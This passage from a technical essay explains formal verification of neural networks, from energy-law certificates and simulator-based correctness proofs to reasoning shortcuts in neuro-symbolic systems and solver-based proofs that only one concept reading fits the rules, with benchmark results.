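where *g* is the strength of gravity. Suppose *m* and *l* are both 1 and *g* is 10. A pendulum at height 0 with a speed of 2 has an energy of 2. If the network predicts a height of 0.1 and a speed of 1.5, the energy would be 1 + 1.125 = 2.125, so the prediction is impossible.

Most verifiers at the time could handle only linear properties, and this formula contains a square. Qin and colleagues enclosed it in a simpler convex region, much as other verifiers enclose a ReLU between straight lines. Their method proved the energy property for 70.0% of small boxes around test states. A much slower check on a grid of 239,000 points estimated the true share at 74.0%. With boxes three times as wide, the gap grew to 22 percentage points.

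The team also compared two networks that predicted single steps about equally well on test data. One provably obeyed the energy law around 64% of test states and the other around 35%. Over 200 steps, the first network's predicted motion followed the true motion closely and came to rest. The second's kept swinging, a fault that checking against the specification had detected but ordinary testing had missed.

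However, a network can obey the law, as a correct one would, and still predict the motion wrongly. For example, a network that always predicted the pendulum would stay where it is would never raise the energy, so it would pass. The boxes also let height and horizontal position vary separately, so they include positions that a rigid pendulum cannot reach.

The same paper has a specification for handwritten digits, which requires the sum of two predicted digits to have an expected error of at most 1. The team had no formula for which digit an image shows, so they used the usual small regions around labelled test images.

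### From a simulator to the world

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that a network's answers were correct to within a tolerance, and not merely consistent with a law. Their network looks at a picture of a road and estimates the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle. The road is a simple geometric model, and a formula computes the 32 × 32 picture for any camera position. Their method has four steps:

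1. Divide all the camera positions into small tiles, such as offsets from 10 to 10.1 combined with a narrow range of angles.
2. Use the formula to find a box of pixel values that contains every picture the camera could take from that tile.
3. Have a verifier bound the network's output over the box, for instance between 9.8 and 10.4.
4. Compare the two ranges. The error in this tile is at most 0.4, the larger of 10.4 − 10 and 10.1 − 9.8.

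The largest error over all the tiles is an upper limit on the error for any picture the formula can produce. Yang and Rinard proved good accuracy for the vast majority of camera positions.

This kind of proof also reveals when an image has lost information. If two camera positions gave the same picture, the network would give the same answer for both, so the error limit could not fall below half the distance between them. A proof of this form would have failed for the pans of wax that look identical at 65°C and 75°C, whereas a certificate over latents can succeed.

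For a probe that reads a simulator variable, such as whether a pedestrian is within 20 metres, the simulator's record gives the correct answer. The verifier would have to handle the image formula, the encoder and the probe together, and the number of tiles grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 intervals for each variable, two variables produce 10,000 tiles and six produce a trillion.

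A proof like this covers only pictures that the simulator can generate. In Yang and Rinard's simulator, the road always has the same width, its lines always have the same brightness, and there is never rain, a shadow or another car. A real photograph will almost never match one of these pictures exactly. The correct answers also come from the simulator, so the man carrying plywood counts as a pedestrian only if somebody modeled him.

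Later work replaces the formula with a learned image generator. In *Generate and Verify* (2020), a decoder turns a description of the scene into an image, and the verifier checks the perception network against that description. This extends the method to scenes that nobody can write a formula for, but the proof covers only generated images, as in Parameshwaran and Wang's driving study. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that the generator also determines how much variation the proof covers. A deterministic generator produces one image per state, so the proof leaves out variation such as the difference between noon and dusk at the same spot. A generator with random variation can include such differences if it has learned them.

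Failures carry over to the real world more easily than proofs do. An engineer can confirm a simulated failure with one real photograph, which would not be enough to confirm a proof. The same paper cites Ward and colleagues (2026), who found that failures in world models also occurred on real systems.

### Rules that more than one meaning satisfies

When nobody can compute a concept from the input, people may still know rules that connect it to other things. A *neuro-symbolic* system is designed to use such rules. A network identifies concepts in an image, and a logical program derives the answer from them. Engineers usually train the whole system on the final answers alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

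*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a fault in this approach called a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the system gets the answers right and obeys every rule, but its concepts mean something other than their names suggest. In the paper's example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should, so neither the training data nor the rule can reveal the mistake. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during emergencies.

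A proof that the first car stops whenever either flag is on would be correct but unhelpful. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, warns that wrongly learned concepts undermine verification for this reason.

The number of possible shortcuts can be very large. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) count them for a system that must report whether three bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Four of the eight combinations are odd and four are even. The network can answer correctly while reading each odd combination as any of the four odd ones and each even combination as any of the four even ones. That allows 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings, of which one is intended. If the network must read different combinations differently, 4! × 4! = 576 readings remain. People would then have to label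 six of the eight combinations to rule out every shortcut, and the number of labels needed roughly doubles with each extra bit.

The design of the network can remove the problem in this case. If one small network reads each bit separately, it can read the bit correctly, reverse it, or always output 0 or 1. Reversing all three bits turns odd into even, and a constant output always gives the same answer, so only the correct reading fits. In the 2023 experiments, the training data included all eight combinations, but every near-perfect model without such a restriction still learned a shortcut on this task, while none with the restriction did.

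The systems learned shortcuts again when the data was incomplete. In one test, they learned to add handwritten digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits (these are F1 scores, which count both misses and false alarms). On real driving images, a system trained without concept labels scored 71.4 on the car's actions and 39.4 on the 21 concepts behind them. Labelling the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

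### Proving that only one reading fits

A stricter set of rules might leave only the intended reading. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) shows how to prove whether a given set does.

Suppose a network sorts images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 into four groups, A, B, C and D, with one digit in each group. Nobody has told it which group is which digit. The intended reading is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3, and there are two rules: A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight one-to-one readings satisfy both:

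| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If a person labels an image from group A as 0, only the first two rows remain. Labelling an image from group B as 1 then leaves only the intended reading. Labelling one from group D instead would add nothing, because once A is 0, the first rule already makes D equal to 3.

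No strategy could guarantee success with one label here. A label has four possible values, so one label can distinguish at most four readings, and two can distinguish at most sixteen. In general, with *r* classes and *k* unintended readings, a person needs at least log(*k* + 1) / log *r* labels, rounded up. Labelling every group on which the readings disagree is always enough.

A natural way to look for shortcuts is to take the intended reading, swap two of the meanings, and check whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the rules allow only one reading, every such swap breaks a rule, but that the converse is false. Their counterexample has three groups, A, B and C, and two rules. B is one more than A, and C is one more than B, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. The intended reading is (0, 1, 2). Swapping any two values breaks a rule, yet (1, 2, 0) and (2,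 0, 1) also satisfy both rules, because shifting every value by the same amount around the circle preserves their order.

Traffic lights that cycle from green to yellow to red have the same structure. A network could classify each colour as the next one in the cycle, and so every red light as green, without breaking the rule about their order. One example of a red light, labelled as red, would rule this out.

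The general method searches over whole readings instead of swaps. A program first checks that the intended reading satisfies every rule. It then excludes that reading and uses a logic solver to look for another one-to-one reading that also satisfies every rule. If the solver proves that there is none, the intended reading is unique. Any other reading it finds is a shortcut, which the engineer can rule out by adding a label before running the search again.

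Deciding whether a set of rules allows only one reading is coNP-complete. If a solver finds a second reading, anyone can check it quickly, but there is no known way to give equally short evidence that none exists. Takemura and colleagues prove coNP-completeness by translating any logical formula into a set of rules that has a second reading exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Known methods can therefore take exponential time in the worst case. Counting all the shortcuts is at least as hard.

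### Results on eight tasks

The team ran the search on eight tasks from a standard collection of benchmarks. Even with 21 concepts, it took about half a second, though it stopped after finding 10,000 alternatives. The table gives the number of unintended readings, first when two outputs may share a meaning and then when the reading must be one-to-one. The last column shows how many meanings a simple repair program had to fix to leave only the intended reading when outputs may share a meaning.

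| Task | Outputs | Unintended readings, repeats allowed | Unintended readings, one-to-one | Meanings fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
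| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

In the arithmetic tasks, one or two labels were enough, which supports the idea that rules can fix meanings. In BDD-OIA, however, the repair program had to fix all 21 meanings, so the rules saved no labels. Fewer labels might be enough, since the program does not look for the smallest repair. The team also represented the driving rules with eight handmade examples, and the full dataset might exclude more readings.

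The two failures are hard to explain. Each step of the published repair algorithm fixes the meaning of a different output, so the algorithm should finish within 8 steps on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA, but the reported experiments had no success after 100 steps. Choosing repairs at random worked in 80% of runs on CLE4EVR, with about seven meanings fixed. The program used in the experiments may differ from the published algorithm.

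### What the uniqueness proof assumes

The solver never looks at an image, so its result applies to a real network only if several other things are true.

A task of this kind needs a finite list of classes linked by exact rules, such as digits or chess pieces. "Harmful request" does not qualify, because nobody has divided it into a fixed set of categories that obey rules like those of arithmetic.

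The network must already separate the classes. If group B contains all the 1s and a few badly written 2s, any digit assigned to B will be wrong for some of its images, even if the solver has proved that assignment unique.

The rules must also be true of the world. If a rule lists only pedestrians and red lights as causes for a car to stop, but the training data includes cars that stopped for fallen trees, a network can satisfy the rule only by reporting the tree as a pedestrian or a red light. The network must also obey the rules on every relevant input.

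Requiring readings to be one-to-one can rule out wrong readings that satisfy every rule. The rules for MNIST-Half come from the four sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If two digits may have the same meaning, the network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get all four sums right. A one-to-one reading excludes this, but training on the sums does not force a network to learn one. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, report that tying each network output to a single logical statement during training makes shortcuts much less common.

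### Proving that several probes obey the rules

Verification could help with the assumption that the network obeys the rules on every relevant input. Suppose a digit probe reads pairs of images from an account book that records each pair's total. An engineer could fit regions to the activations of pairs that total 3 and have a verifier prove that the probe's two answers add up to 3 throughout those regions. If the regions cover all such pairs, the rule holds even for pairs nobody has tested. Together with the other assumptions and the uniqueness proof, this theorem about activations would imply that the probe reads digits correctly.

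The joint proof reduces to four certificates of the usual kind and a handful of tests. The engineer would need a separate region for each digit, because a single box that includes both "0 then 3" and "3 then 0" also includes "0 then 0", where a correct probe's answers add up to 0. Once the verifier has proved that the probe gives a single answer throughout each region, testing one pair of images from each combination is enough to check the rule everywhere in those regions.

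Most of the labels are needed to show that each region contains only one digit. If 299 randomly chosen images from a region include no wrong digits, an engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the images there are wrong. Four regions require 1,196 labels. Naming the regions takes four more labels without the rules, or two with them, so the uniqueness proof saves two labels out of 1,200.

The best argument for using rules is that recorded totals can partly check whether the probe reads digits correctly. If the probe reads a badly written 2 as a 1, the total computed from its readings will not match the recorded total whenever the other digit is read correctly. A business may have thousands of totals on file, so it can test the probe without labelling any digits. The totals are still information about the world that somebody had to record, and the verifier cannot replace them.

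Rules that relate the probes only to one another provide much weaker evidence. Probes named "red light" and "green light" would satisfy the rule "never both at once" even if they detected left and right bends, and a verifier could prove the rule over any region where they never fire together. A probe can also satisfy a rule by never firing. Takemura and Inoue give the example of a network that has no labelled 6s and must learn them from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, and then it learns nothing about 6s.

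A few labels can help a lot when the network already groups the images well. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes systems that learn each concept from labelled prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4% to 96%. Labels are most useful where the rules treat two concepts alike. For example, if a car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, no number of recorded stops would reveal that it classifies pedestrians as red lights, but a labelled image of a pedestrian at a green light could.
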